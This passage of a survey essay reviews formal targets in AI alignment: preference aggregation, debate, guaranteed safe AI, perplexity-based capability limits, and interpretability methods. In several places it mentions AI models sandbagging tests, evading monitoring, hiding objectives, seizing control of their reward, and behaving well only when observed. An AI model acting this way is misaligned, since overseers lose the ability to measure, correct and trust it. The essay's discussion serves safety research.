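The formula treats all the judgements as if they came from one person who sometimes wavers. Anand Siththaranjan and colleagues showed in 2023 that when people do disagree, this amounts to using the Borda count. Suppose raters rank three answers as follows, and developers compare every pair equally often:

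| Share of raters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | A | B | C |
| 40% | B | C | A |

Answer A wins 60% of its comparisons with B and 60% of those with C, an average of 60%. Answer B wins 40% of its comparisons with A and all of those with C, an average of 70%. B therefore gets the higher score, although most raters prefer A to B. If the developers had left C out, A would have scored higher. This dependence on C violates Arrow's independence condition. It matters who chose the alternatives here, because few people know which answers a developer happened to compare, whereas the candidates in an election are public.

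Researchers later found more problems of this kind. Luise Ge and colleagues proved in 2024 that when scores must be a weighted sum of an answer's features, the standard method can rank one answer above another even though every rater prefers the other. In 2025, Ariel Procaccia and colleagues showed that adding near-copies of an answer to the training data can change the result, and proposed giving similar answers less weight.

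In 2025, Paul Gölz and colleagues showed that the standard method's results can fall arbitrarily far below the highest possible average satisfaction, depending on which pairs of answers developers compare. A different method looks for a mixture of answers that raters would prefer to any rival at least half the time, and it has the best possible guarantee. These are worst-case results, so, as with PAC learning, they don't show how badly the standard method does on ordinary data.

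Arrow's framework has been productive here because it gave researchers a list of conditions to check, and the failures they found suggested repairs. Its old weakness, that it uses only rankings, is also easier to avoid, because developers can ask raters how much they care, or why. But Sen's point still holds, because someone has to decide how to compare one rater's strong feelings with another's mild ones.

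### Debate

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems on questions too hard for people to answer themselves. Two systems argue for different answers, and a human judge picks the winner.

To see why this might work, suppose the debaters disagree about the sum of about a million numbers, which the judge has no time to add up. The judge asks each for the subtotals of the two halves. The debaters must disagree about at least one half, so the judge picks a half they disagree about and asks again. After 20 rounds, they disagree about a single number, and the judge looks it up.

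Irving and colleagues stated the general result in terms of complexity theory. A judge limited to polynomial time who reads one written proof can check answers to problems in NP, which includes the scheduling and routing problems. The same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE by watching a debate between perfect players. PSPACE contains every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, and most researchers believe it is much larger than NP.

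In experiments with human debaters, Beth Barnes and Christiano found in 2020 that a dishonest debater can build a long argument containing a mistake that neither side can find, so the honest debater can't tell the judge where to look. Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras published protocols in 2023 in which the honest debater needs only polynomial time, even against an opponent with exponentially more. In 2025, they addressed hidden mistakes with a version in which one side splits a claim into parts and the other estimates how likely each part is to be true. Their guarantee holds only if the answer isn't too sensitive to small errors in those estimates.

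Of the targets discussed here, debate looks most like the definitions that succeeded in cryptography. It limits the observer's computing power from the start, and it comes with theorems about a task people want done. Researchers have also fixed faults in it quickly. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues tested debate on questions about stories the judges hadn't read. Human judges got 88% right, compared with 60% without help.

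The theorems leave out the judges' biases. The judge in a proof either checks each small step correctly or makes random errors that repetition can remove, but people make the same mistakes repeatedly. Training debaters to win also trains them to find arguments that people wrongly accept, so the problem will probably get worse with optimization.

### Guaranteed safe AI

David Dalrymple and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Russell, proposed a more ambitious standard in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). It has three parts: a mathematical model of how the AI system affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification in the model. If W is the world model, π the AI system's behaviour and φ the specification, the verifier has to prove something like

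P(φ holds | W, π) ≥ 1 − ε

for some small ε.

Formally verifying safety seems feasible for an AI system that runs a chemical plant. Engineers have good models of pressure and temperature, and "the tank stays below its pressure limit" covers most of what they want to prevent. For a system that answers questions from the public, the specification would have to define which answers help someone build a weapon, and the model would have to predict what people do with those answers. Better automated theorem provers make verification easier, but they don't supply the specification or the model.

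Robust control is the closest comparison. Its theorems also guarantee safety only within stated limits on how wrong the model can be, and engineers found them very useful because they could measure those limits on real machines. Dalrymple and colleagues want the world model to include its own uncertainty, but nobody knows how to measure how wrong the model might be for a system that acts on people. A system optimizing within the guarantee may also favor plans that lead to situations where the model is poor, because plans can look better there than they are.

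### Perplexity as a limit on capability

In November 2026, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, but a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents this as a way to preserve "humanity's control over its own future". Altman and Brockman suggest perplexity as the shared measure, a formal quantity they call their "closest approximation of model IQ".

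Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. Language models read text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and give a probability to each possible next token. If p(xᵢ) is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, the average number of bits of surprise over N tokens is

L = −(1/N) Σ log₂ p(xᵢ)

and the perplexity is 2ᴸ. For example, if a model gives probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4 to four tokens, the surprises are 1, 2, 3 and 2 bits, which average 2. The perplexity is 4, so the model did as well as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. L is the model's loss, and lower values of either number mean better predictions.

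Pachocki (2026) argues for perplexity as a measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, saying that modern AI's intelligence comes mostly from training a predictor on a very large amount of text. By Shannon's coding theorem, a good predictor is also a good compressor. Perplexity is also useful for tracking progress. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found from OpenAI's figures that pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that.

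Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, agrees that loss is an excellent research tool and shares Anthropic's own figures, but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. Companies measure it after pretraining, when a model has only learned to predict text. They then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for things like solving problems and writing working code, and loss doesn't capture what it learns there. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives Kaplan's numbers for four OpenAI models, with scores from Anthropic's version of an index of general capability:

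| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable.

The other two drawbacks concern how companies would respond. According to the Chinese news report *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (凤凰网科技, 2026), Kaplan thinks a company could change its training to make the loss look worse without making the model less capable, at almost no cost. A limit on pretraining would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce misaligned systems. Anthropic has evidence that flaws in its own reinforcement learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

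This is a version of Neth's problem. A company that can't improve the feature under the limit will put its resources into features the limit doesn't cover. Shannon's theorem makes loss an exact measure of how well a model compresses text, but no theorem connects loss to what a model can do after further training, or to whether people can still monitor the model. Loss is also hard to compare between companies. OpenAI measures it on its own code and Anthropic uses different data, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable. A shared public text would solve that, but models might have seen it in training.

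Kaplan would keep publishing loss but add a measure of capability after all training, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Faisal adds that Kaplan wants outside auditors working inside the companies to check the figures. The added measures relate more directly to the dangers, and a company would find it harder to satisfy all of them without slowing down. They are also less exact than perplexity, and a model that can tell when it is being tested might do badly on purpose.

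Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would enforce it, or what would happen to a company that broke it. They expect the limits to change over time, which leaves room to replace the measure if it fails. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, had already shown that capability can rise a long way while loss stays the same.

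## How do interpretability's formal targets compare?

A complete list of a network's weights determines everything the network will do, but nobody would accept it as an explanation. People usually want something simpler than the network that still predicts its behaviour on untested inputs. They also want a description of the real mechanism, so they can predict the effect of changing one part of the network.

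Developers can't get this from behavioural tests alone, because networks that pass the same tests can work differently. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues add that training can in theory favour a simple but misaligned solution over a complex one that fits the data better. Researchers have therefore looked for mathematical ways to describe what happens inside a network.

### Information inside a network

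In 2015, Naftali Tishby and Noga Zaslavsky proposed describing a network's layers with Shannon's mutual information. Let X be the input, Y the correct label and T the layer's activations, which are the numbers its units output. On their account, a good layer keeps what the input reveals about the label and forgets everything else, so it makes this quantity small:

I(X;T) − β I(T;Y)

The number β sets the weight given to information about the label. Tishby and two colleagues introduced this trade-off, called the information bottleneck, in 1999.

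In 2017, Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported that small networks learn in two phases. First the network fits the labels, and I(T;Y) rises. Then, in a much longer phase, I(X;T) falls. They argued that this compression is why networks do well on new examples.

The difficulty is that an ordinary network involves no randomness. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby used 4,096 equally likely inputs, so each input carries 12 bits. If no two inputs produce exactly the same activations, the activations determine the input, so I(X;T) is 12 bits in every layer, before and after training. For inputs that vary continuously, I(X;T) is usually infinite.

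Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's figures could change during training because they sorted each activation into one of 30 bins. A small example shows what binning can do. Suppose a unit multiplies its input by a weight and applies the function tanh, which squeezes every number into the range from −1 to 1. The input is 0.5, 1, 1.5 or 2 with equal probability, and each bin is 0.05 wide:

| Weight | Outputs | Information after binning |
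|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46, 0.76, 0.91, 0.96 | 2 bits |
| 3 | 0.91, 0.995, 0.9998, 0.99999 | 0.8 bits |

Training tends to increase the weights, which pushes outputs into the last bin, so the unit seems to lose information about its input. Most modern networks use functions such as ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged. With ReLU, a larger weight spreads the outputs further apart, and the measured information stays at 2 bits.

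In 2018, Andrew Saxe and colleagues found that tanh networks appeared to compress but ReLU networks mostly didn't, and that compression had no clear connection with success on new examples. In 2019, Ziv Goldfeld and colleagues concluded that the binned figures measure how tightly activations cluster, which may be worth knowing, rather than information about the input.

The psychologists who measured memory in bits made a similar mistake when they borrowed Shannon's quantity without the theorem that justified it. Kenji Kawaguchi and colleagues did prove in 2023 that a bound on a network's error can depend on I(X;T), but getting a useful figure still requires adding noise or choosing bins. Mutual information works normally when the question involves real randomness, such as how much we can learn about one randomly chosen word in a language model's output from another. The usable information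 of Xu and colleagues seems more promising for comparing layers, because it can rise as later layers make the label easier to read.

### Sparse autoencoders

A single unit in a language model often responds to several unrelated things. One explanation is that the model represents more features than it has units, by giving each feature its own direction in the space of activations. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that tries to recover these directions. It turns the activations x into a long list of numbers f₁, f₂ and so on, most of them zero, and uses them to rebuild x as x̂. Training minimizes

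‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|f₁| + |f₂| + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty for using many units, with its strength set by λ. In 2024, Anthropic trained autoencoders with up to 34 million units on its model Claude 3 Sonnet. One unit responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers forced it to stay on, the model mentioned the bridge constantly.

Researchers want to find the features that the model uses, but neither term of the objective depends on what the model does with x. The objective is therefore a proxy, and the wrong features can score better on it. Suppose a model represents "animal" as the direction (1, 0) and "lion" as (0, 1), so a lion produces x = (1, 1). An autoencoder could use one unit for each feature, with a penalty of 2λ, or a lion unit that points along (1, 1), with a penalty of about 1.41λ. Both rebuild x perfectly, so training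 favours the second, and the animal unit stays off for lions. David Chanin and colleagues found this in real models in 2024. For example, a unit that seemed to detect words beginning with S missed the word "short".

Several tests in 2025 went badly for sparse autoencoders:

- **Usefulness.** Researchers at Google DeepMind tried to detect harmful requests. A linear probe, which is just a weighted sum of the activations, was nearly perfect even on unfamiliar kinds of request. Classifiers that used a few autoencoder units did worse on these, and training the autoencoder on chat data closed only about half the gap. The team then gave this research lower priority. In another test, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues tried to make models talk about chosen concepts. On a scale from 0 to 2, autoencoder units scored about 0.17 on average, while simply asking in the prompt scored about 0.89.
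- **Random networks.** Thomas Heap and colleagues trained autoencoders on language models with random weights, which can't have learned anything. By the standard automated scores, their units were about as interpretable as those from trained models.
- **Uniqueness.** Patrick Leask and colleagues found that larger autoencoders discover units that smaller ones miss, and that single units can be broken down further. A unit for Einstein, for instance, split into parts such as "scientist" and "Germany". Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders with 131,000 units on the same data from different random starting points, and only about 30% of the units matched.

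In 2026, Anton Korznikov and colleagues built artificial data with known features. Their autoencoders accounted for 71% of the variation in the data but found only 9% of the features.

Defenders of autoencoders reply that some of these tests measured the wrong thing. Kenny Peng and colleagues argue that autoencoders are for discovering concepts nobody thought to look for, whereas a probe needs labelled examples of a known concept. In 2025, Anthropic trained a model with a hidden objective as an exercise, and three of four teams found it using tools that included autoencoders. Dana Arad and colleagues showed that choosing autoencoder units by their effect on the model's output makes steering two to three times better.

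Later methods also take more account of what the model computes. Anthropic's cross-layer transcoders learn to predict the outputs of layers, so researchers can trace how one feature leads to another. When a model was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it first activated features for Texas. Replacing these with features for California changed its answer from Austin to Sacramento. But when researchers substituted the transcoder for the corresponding parts of a small model, the resulting model's top prediction matched the original's only about half the time. The researchers reported that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

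### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction defines an explanation by the effects of intervening on the network. Suppose we think a network adds a, b and c by first computing s = a + b. We run it on 1, 2, 3 and then on 4, 5, 6. We copy the part we think stores s from the second run into the first. If we are right, the network should now output 9 + 3 = 12.

In general, let τ be a map that translates the network's internal states into the variables of an algorithm. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if, for every intervention i allowed by the definition,

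τ(network after i) = algorithm after τ(i)

In 2023, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues ran this kind of test on a language model with 7 billion parameters. When they asked it whether a price lay between two limits, the model seemed to check each limit separately.

This definition is closer to what people want than the autoencoder's objective, because it tests what the parts of the network do. But researchers don't know in advance where a network stores s, so they have to search for τ. Denis Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that if τ can be any function, almost any network matches any algorithm. They assumed that different inputs produce different internal states, and that changing those states can produce every possible output. A complicated enough τ can then recover the whole input from the internal state and perform the algorithm's computation itself.

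Sutter and colleagues showed this with sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". Language models with random weights can't do this task, but with a flexible τ they matched an algorithm for it on 100% of the interventions. As in the information bottleneck, this happens because a network rarely destroys information about its input, so an observer with unlimited computing power can always find it.

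The usual remedy is to require τ to be linear, so that a proposed match can fail. This assumes that networks store variables as directions. Many seem to, but in 2024 Róbert Csordás and colleagues found small networks that instead use the size of activations to store a word's position in a sequence. Whether a match holds therefore depends on which maps τ we allow, just as usable information depends on which observers we allow.

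### Predicting behaviour better than sampling

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit founded by Paul Christiano, instead judges an explanation by how well a computer can use it to estimate a network's average behaviour. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* presents this as a way to combine interpretability with formal verification, using explanations written in mathematics rather than words.

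Full proofs would be better but are hard to obtain. Suppose an explanation leaves out 10,000 small effects, each of which could change the output by 0.01 in either direction. A proof has to allow for all of them changing the output in the same direction, for a total of 100. If the effects are independent, the total is typically about 1. ARC therefore studies heuristic arguments, which assume independence until someone points out a reason to doubt it.

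Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives the standard that such arguments have to meet. We can always estimate a network's average output μ by running it on N random inputs. The expected squared error is σ²/N, where σ² is the variance of the output. ARC's matching sampling principle is the conjecture that, for every network, there is a short explanation from which an estimator G can do at least as well in about the same time:

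E[(G − μ)²] ≤ σ²/N

Someone could cheat by writing μ into the explanation. ARC prevents this by asking a question about the network chosen at random from a list so long that the explanation can't contain every answer.

The estimator also has to be "mechanistic", which ARC has not formally defined. Roughly, its estimates must never rely on the assumption that untested inputs behave like tested ones. Suppose a simple argument gives an average output of 0, but the output is 1 on each of 100 inputs checked out of 2ⁿ. Sampling would estimate 1, but a mechanistic estimator must return 100/2ⁿ unless it has an explanation for the pattern. Such extreme caution could be useful because a deceptive AI system might behave well on every input that anyone tries.

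Such estimates would be most useful for rare failures. Suppose a disaster requires three independent events, each with a one-in-a-million chance. Sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to see one disaster. Someone who understood this structure could estimate each event's probability separately, with about three million runs in total, and multiply the results.

ARC's main results concern networks with random weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) start from the known distribution of the inputs. They work out the means, variances and covariances of the activations layer by layer, along with higher-order cumulants, which measure departures from a bell-shaped distribution. They prove that, for a fixed number of layers and a small enough required error, their best method is faster than sampling by a factor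 equal to the network's width.

They also tested networks 256 units wide. With two hidden layers, the method's squared error was about 1,000 times lower than sampling's for the same compute, and with four it was 10 to 100 times lower. With eight, the method did worse than sampling once it tracked fourth-order cumulants. In four-layer networks, its probability estimates were within 30% of the true value for events so rare that sampling with similar compute would usually have missed them.

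Autoencoders' scores wrongly suggested that researchers had found learned features in random networks, which have none. ARC's score doesn't have this problem, because an estimate of a random network's output can be right or wrong. But people worry about trained networks. Hilton (2026), in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, compares random networks to the base case of a proof by induction and expects the inductive step, following a network through training, to be much harder. The talk *Low probability estimation* reports earlier experiments on small trained language models, in which methods that used the model's internals did better than simple sampling but worse than more sophisticated kinds of sampling.

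The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* admits that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example of learned structure, and that "continued failure will be a huge red flag". Examining a finished network may also not be enough to explain it. Most cryptographers believe that any program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody with limited computing power can learn anything from its code except what it does. No one could explain a network whose weights were scrambled like this. ARC hopes to avoid the problem by recording structure as training creates it.

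In December 2026, ARC lost one way of making "mechanistic" precise. Its researchers had conjectured that a mechanistic estimator can always do slightly better than sampling. To measure this, they used cumulative squared error. For sampling, the errors with one sample, two samples and so on add up to

σ²(1 + ½ + ⅓ + …)

which is infinite. They conjectured that some mechanistic estimator always has a finite total. ARC could then have told AI systems to search for estimators with a finite total, without defining "mechanistic". But Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026), in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, report that an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample, which they checked in the proof-checking language Lean. It refutes one version of the conjecture and makes the main version very likely false. The proxy had another fault, since some refined kinds of sampling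 also have a finite total but aren't mechanistic. The matching sampling principle itself survives. ARC had spent about a person-year on the stronger conjecture and now considers that a strategic mistake.

### How the four targets compare with the historical cases

We can rate these targets on the criteria that best separated the historical cases, plus uniqueness and exposure to failure:

| Target | Uniqueness | Task theorem | Separable omissions | Exposure |
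|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information bottleneck | No | Partly | No | Yes |
| Sparse autoencoders | No | No | No | Yes |
| Causal abstraction | No | No | Partly | Partly |
| Mechanistic estimation | No | Partly | Partly | Yes |

Sparse autoencoders leave out something important, since pushing harder for sparsity can make the units a worse guide to what the model uses. Causal abstraction leaves out the complexity of τ. Researchers can account for it by restricting τ, but nobody knows the right restriction. Mechanistic estimation has a theorem about a useful task, but so far only for wide random networks. It also leaves out how to find the explanation for a trained network, which could be most of the problem.

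### Practical tasks or full understanding?

In December 2025, Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued for a pragmatic approach to interpretability. They doubted that anyone would fully reverse-engineer large models soon. They recommended choosing a problem that matters for safety, trying simple methods first, and judging progress on tasks with measurable results. For example, Anthropic had suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal signs of recognizing a test and found that the model then misbehaved somewhat more often.

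Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defended the ambitious goal of fully understanding networks. Gao and colleagues had trained small language models in which most weights are zero. The circuits that performed simple tasks were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models of similar ability, and small enough for people to follow. But such models cost much more to train and are far less capable than the best ordinary models.

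The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is ambitious in another sense, because it wants a complete explanation that an algorithm can use, even if that explanation is as long as the network and incomprehensible to people. Complete explanations are difficult even for tiny networks. In January 2026, ARC's *AlgZoo* offered models with 8 to 1,408 parameters as test cases that are still challenging.

The pragmatists have the better evidence so far. Comparisons with simple methods showed weaknesses in autoencoders that were not apparent from striking examples like the Golden Gate Bridge feature. But success on today's tasks is also a proxy. A probe for harmful requests works because people can supply examples of such requests, but nobody can supply reliable examples of a highly capable model secretly working against its developers.

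Pragmatists would find it useful to estimate the chance of rare failures, and doing this well might require the understanding that ambitious researchers want. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has begun to test whether it does. Its *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* invites people to estimate the average output of random networks with eight hidden layers. ARC expects the best methods to be mechanistic, but entrants can use any method, including sampling.

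## Should alignment researchers formalize early or wait?

When researchers state a problem precisely, they can find out they were wrong, as the Alignment Research Center did with its conjecture about estimators. They can also spend years on a precise version of the wrong problem. Alignment researchers disagree about which outcome is more likely. Some want to formalize the problem before anyone builds systems far more capable than people. Others want to learn from existing systems first, or to keep several definitions in use at once.

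### The chess analogy

In 1836, Edgar Allan Poe argued that the Mechanical Turk, a touring machine that seemed to play chess, must have a person hidden inside. He was right, but part of his argument was that no machine could play chess. He wrote that each step in a calculation follows necessarily from the one before, whereas no chess move necessarily follows from any other.

Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, described how a machine could in principle play perfectly. It would list every possible move, every reply, and so on to the end of the game, then work backwards from the results. With about 30 legal moves in each position, a move and a reply give roughly 1,000 possibilities, so a game of 40 moves each gives

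(10³)⁴⁰ = 10¹²⁰

variations. A machine that checked a million of them per second would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move. A computer, Deep Blue, first beat the world champion in a match in 1997.

In 2015, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that then worked mainly on the mathematics of alignment, used this history to justify its approach. Its director, Nate Soares, argued that if we can't say how to write a program even for a computer the size of Jupiter, we aren't ready to write a practical version.

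Soares's example for AI was a program that makes as much diamond as possible, where diamond means carbon atoms each bonded to four others. Researchers know how to maximize a score with unlimited computing power. Marcus Hutter's design, AIXI, considers every possible explanation of what it has observed, gives simpler explanations more weight, and picks the actions that these explanations predict will lead to the highest score. But AIXI's explanations only have to predict observations. To maximize diamond, a program would have to identify which parts of an explanation represent carbon atoms, and still be able to do so after learning that atoms consist of smaller particles. Soares wrote that nobody knew how to do this, even with unlimited computing power.

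A precise design can be useful even if nobody could ever run it. The essay *Unbounded analysis* points out that critics could show that AIXI, one such design, would try to seize control of its own score. Because AIXI was defined exactly, nobody could reply that they had meant something else.

Shannon's paper supports the analogy only in part. He spent about a paragraph on perfect play, then said that it was not the problem he wanted to solve. His practical program would look a few moves ahead and score the resulting positions with a rough formula such as

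f = 9(Q − Q′) + 5(R − R′) + 3(B − B′ + N − N′) + (P − P′) + …

where the letters count White's queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns, and the primed letters count Black's. It would then work backwards from these scores, so it did borrow its structure from the perfect player. But chess came with an exact goal, checkmate, and Shannon gave this as a reason for choosing it. Alignment researchers don't have an exact goal to start from.

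Assuming unlimited computing power can also create problems that real systems wouldn't have. In a reply to MIRI's post, one reader argued that the diamond puzzle arises because AIXI looks for a single true model of the world, and that model might not contain carbon atoms. A system with limited resources would switch between models, as people do when they think about tables and then about electrons. It would face the different problem of keeping its models consistent. This objection is serious because the same assumption once made good ciphers look worthless.

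*Unbounded analysis* acknowledges a similar danger. Researchers wanted to know how a system could build a successor that keeps its goals. With unlimited computing power, the system could simulate the successor, but then it would have to be larger than the successor, so it could never build a more capable one. Assuming unlimited computing power had removed the hard part of the problem. The essay recommends turning this objection into a new requirement, that the system must be able to trust a successor without predicting everything it will do. It also says that a paper that was too easy to write is a warning sign.

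### Will there be a second try?

The other main argument for formalizing early is that people may not get a chance to learn from their mistakes. In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, Eliezer Yudkowsky compares building superintelligent AI to launching a space probe. Engineers could update the Viking 1 Mars lander's software by radio, which let them fix many mistakes. But in November 1982, an update meant to protect the battery overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. Because this broke the radio link they needed to fix it, they never regained contact. Similarly, developers can correct an AI system's faults only as long as the system doesn't prevent them from doing so.

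Yudkowsky's argument supports every kind of preparation, including experiments, and he calls it a strawman to read it as a case for perfecting a theory before building anything. NASA's engineers knew the relevant physics and had experience from earlier missions, but the agency still lost another probe, the Mars Observer, three days before it was due to enter orbit in 1993. He also thinks that statistical guarantees fail when a system meets conditions unlike those it was tested in. His argument therefore favours formal work mainly for questions that experiments can't answer in advance.

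In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024), Joe Carlsmith questions whether there has to be a single decisive attempt, an idea he ties to the first time AI systems could disempower humanity if they tried. If systems become dangerous gradually and their early failures are obvious, researchers could revise a bad definition several times.

### The case for waiting

*Alignment needs empirical evidence* (2022) argues that most fields have made very little progress without a steady supply of new evidence. Even the most successful formalizations came after a lot of practical experience. Turing analysed a job that thousands of clerks were doing, and Shannon could draw on decades of work with telegraphs and radio. Nobody has yet aligned a system more capable than people, so alignment researchers have no comparable practice to analyse.

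Choosing a definition too soon also leads people to work on whatever they can prove. MIRI openly looked for problems on which "we can do productive mathematical research". That was sensible for a team of three, but the problems that suit today's mathematics may not be the most important. *Is theory good or bad for AI safety?* describes "elegance traps", in which researchers have some early success with one big programme and keep extending it long after it has stopped producing new ideas. Adam Shimi (2021) suggests in *Alignment Research = Conceptual Alignment Research + Applied Alignment Research* that people end up studying a definition instead of the idea behind it because the formal model looks much more serious.

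Soares cited the history of expert systems as a precedent for theoretical work. These programs reasoned from large collections of handwritten rules, and he credited Judea Pearl and others with replacing many of them by giving reasoning under uncertainty a sound mathematical basis. Another reader of MIRI's post answered that Pearl's methods replaced handwritten rules in only a few areas, such as medical diagnosis. In most others, the reader said, the rules remained in use until they were replaced by neural networks, which engineers developed largely by trial and error.

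### Does agent foundations need experiments?

In 2025, researchers on the online forum LessWrong argued about whether to formalize early in agent foundations, the attempt to understand agents and goals in general rather than any particular AI system. Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, wrote that he found it hard to see how experiments would be relevant to his work. His model was computability, where researchers who had the right definition could answer important questions without checking them against the world. He accepted that they needed some experience first. He thought Archimedes could not have worked out the theory of computation, even though he was surrounded by people who could calculate.

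One critic replied that language models are easy to experiment on, and that a theory that explains nothing about them or about people is unlikely to be right about later systems. The critic added that we remember the mathematics that turned out to be useful and forget the rest. A defender answered that most experiments are forgotten too, and that Einstein and Galileo got some of their central ideas from thought experiments. The critic responded that physicists accepted those ideas only after testing them.

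In 2026, a contributor to *Agent foundations reminds me of continental philosophy* pointed out that nobody can experiment on superintelligence before it exists. Another writer argued that agency either has a self-contained theory, which needs no experiments, or has no general theory at all. But experiments could help determine which of these is true.

I think the critics have the stronger argument. Existing agents can provide counterexamples to a theorem about all agents. If the theorem is only about ideal agents, someone has to give reasons to expect future systems to be close to ideal.

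But waiting has drawbacks too. Experimenters need to decide what to measure, and without a definition they may not notice that they are measuring different things. Rob Bensinger of MIRI, replying to Shimi, said that the institute had broadened its research mainly because it came to expect advanced AI sooner, which left less time to finish the theory. Shorter timelines also leave less time to wait for evidence.

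### Keeping several definitions

Researchers can hedge by developing several definitions at once. For example, Thornley's agents are indifferent to when they are shut down, while Nayebi's prefer to obey. A situation where the two behave differently is a good test of what we want from a corrigible system, and researchers with only one definition might never think of it. Shimi similarly argues that we need experiments to get ideas we can apply, and conceptual work to know what to look for in those experiments.

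The drawback is that a small field has to divide its effort, and theorems about one definition may not carry over to another. Several definitions can also share a fault. The equivalent definitions of randomness, for example, all ignored running time. Working with several definitions therefore reduces the risk of relying on a bad one only if they rest on different assumptions. One way to find such definitions is to follow Wentworth's advice and start from several very different uses of a concept.

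### What the disagreement depends on

These researchers disagree about whether failures will be visible in time. The flaws in k-anonymity came to light within a few years because attackers published what they found. But a capable AI system that had learned to satisfy a bad definition might behave well until it could no longer be corrected. The more likely this is, the stronger the case for developing theory now, although a theory developed without feedback is also more likely to be wrong.

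They also disagree about how much today's systems resemble later ones, and MIRI's record on this is mixed. In 2015 it expected that a highly reliable AI system would need at least some components built from the ground up for safety and transparency. The most capable systems are now large trained networks, which nobody designed to be easy to inspect. But the diamond problem is still relevant, because interpretability researchers are also trying to find where a model of the world represents particular things.

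Finally, some wrong definitions may be harder to abandon than others. Cryptographers could usually restate their theorems when they changed a definition. Economists found it much harder to give up expected utility because they had built it into a large body of work. If companies or governments wrote a measure such as perplexity into an agreement, they would have to renegotiate the agreement to correct the measure. So it may be reasonable for researchers to try out definitions early while regulators wait.

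### When proofs become cheap

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by an AI model, with full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that about 45% of them came with Lean code.

In November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, both with versions in Lean, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The result concerns two numbers that we can calculate from a square table of numbers. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), they are

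determinant = ad − bc

permanent = ad + bc

There are fast ways to calculate the determinant of a large table, but the new theorem shows that no polynomial number of additions and multiplications is enough to calculate the permanent. In *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow calls it the most important result in computational complexity so far this year. Valiant, who later defined PAC learning, had stated the question precisely in the late 1970s, so the AI systems could start from an exact problem.

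If AI systems can prove hard theorems once someone states them, stating the right theorem becomes the bottleneck. In *The fall of the theorem economy* (spring 2026), Bessis recalls that the hard part of one of his best results was finding the definitions, after which the proof took only a few pages. He quotes the mathematician Peter Scholze, who cares most about definitions but thinks it "impossible to find the right definitions by pure thought". Scholze thinks mathematicians find them by working on problems that can't be solved without a new concept. This gives some support to both formalizing early and waiting, since definitions would become more valuable, but people seem to need to work on real problems to find them.

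At the end of 2024, a LessWrong post predicted that AI would soon write near-superhuman proofs in Lean and said theorists had two to three months to prepare. It urged them to agree on formal definitions in every area of theoretical AI safety and draw up lists of 100 to 1,000 questions each. It said they would not need to formalize proofs of known theorems.

The prediction was right about the direction but too early. Mathematicians were also better prepared than alignment researchers. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a collection led by Google DeepMind that has been public since May 2025 and now contains 7,559 statements in Lean, including 1,642 open problems. In 2026, when someone announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem about polynomials, mathematicians could check a formal proof against a statement already in the collection.

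The nearest equivalent in AI safety seems to be a public collection that a mathematician opened in 2026, with more than 100 pages of problems written by Claude and GPT models. In the same discussion, another participant thought many problems in agent foundations were too hard or too poorly defined. One such problem is how to say what would follow if a false mathematical statement were true. People have to decide what properties a good answer should have before they can ask an AI system to prove anything about this problem. That decision may be most of the work, although it looked like preparation in the 2024 proposal.

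### Proving the wrong statement

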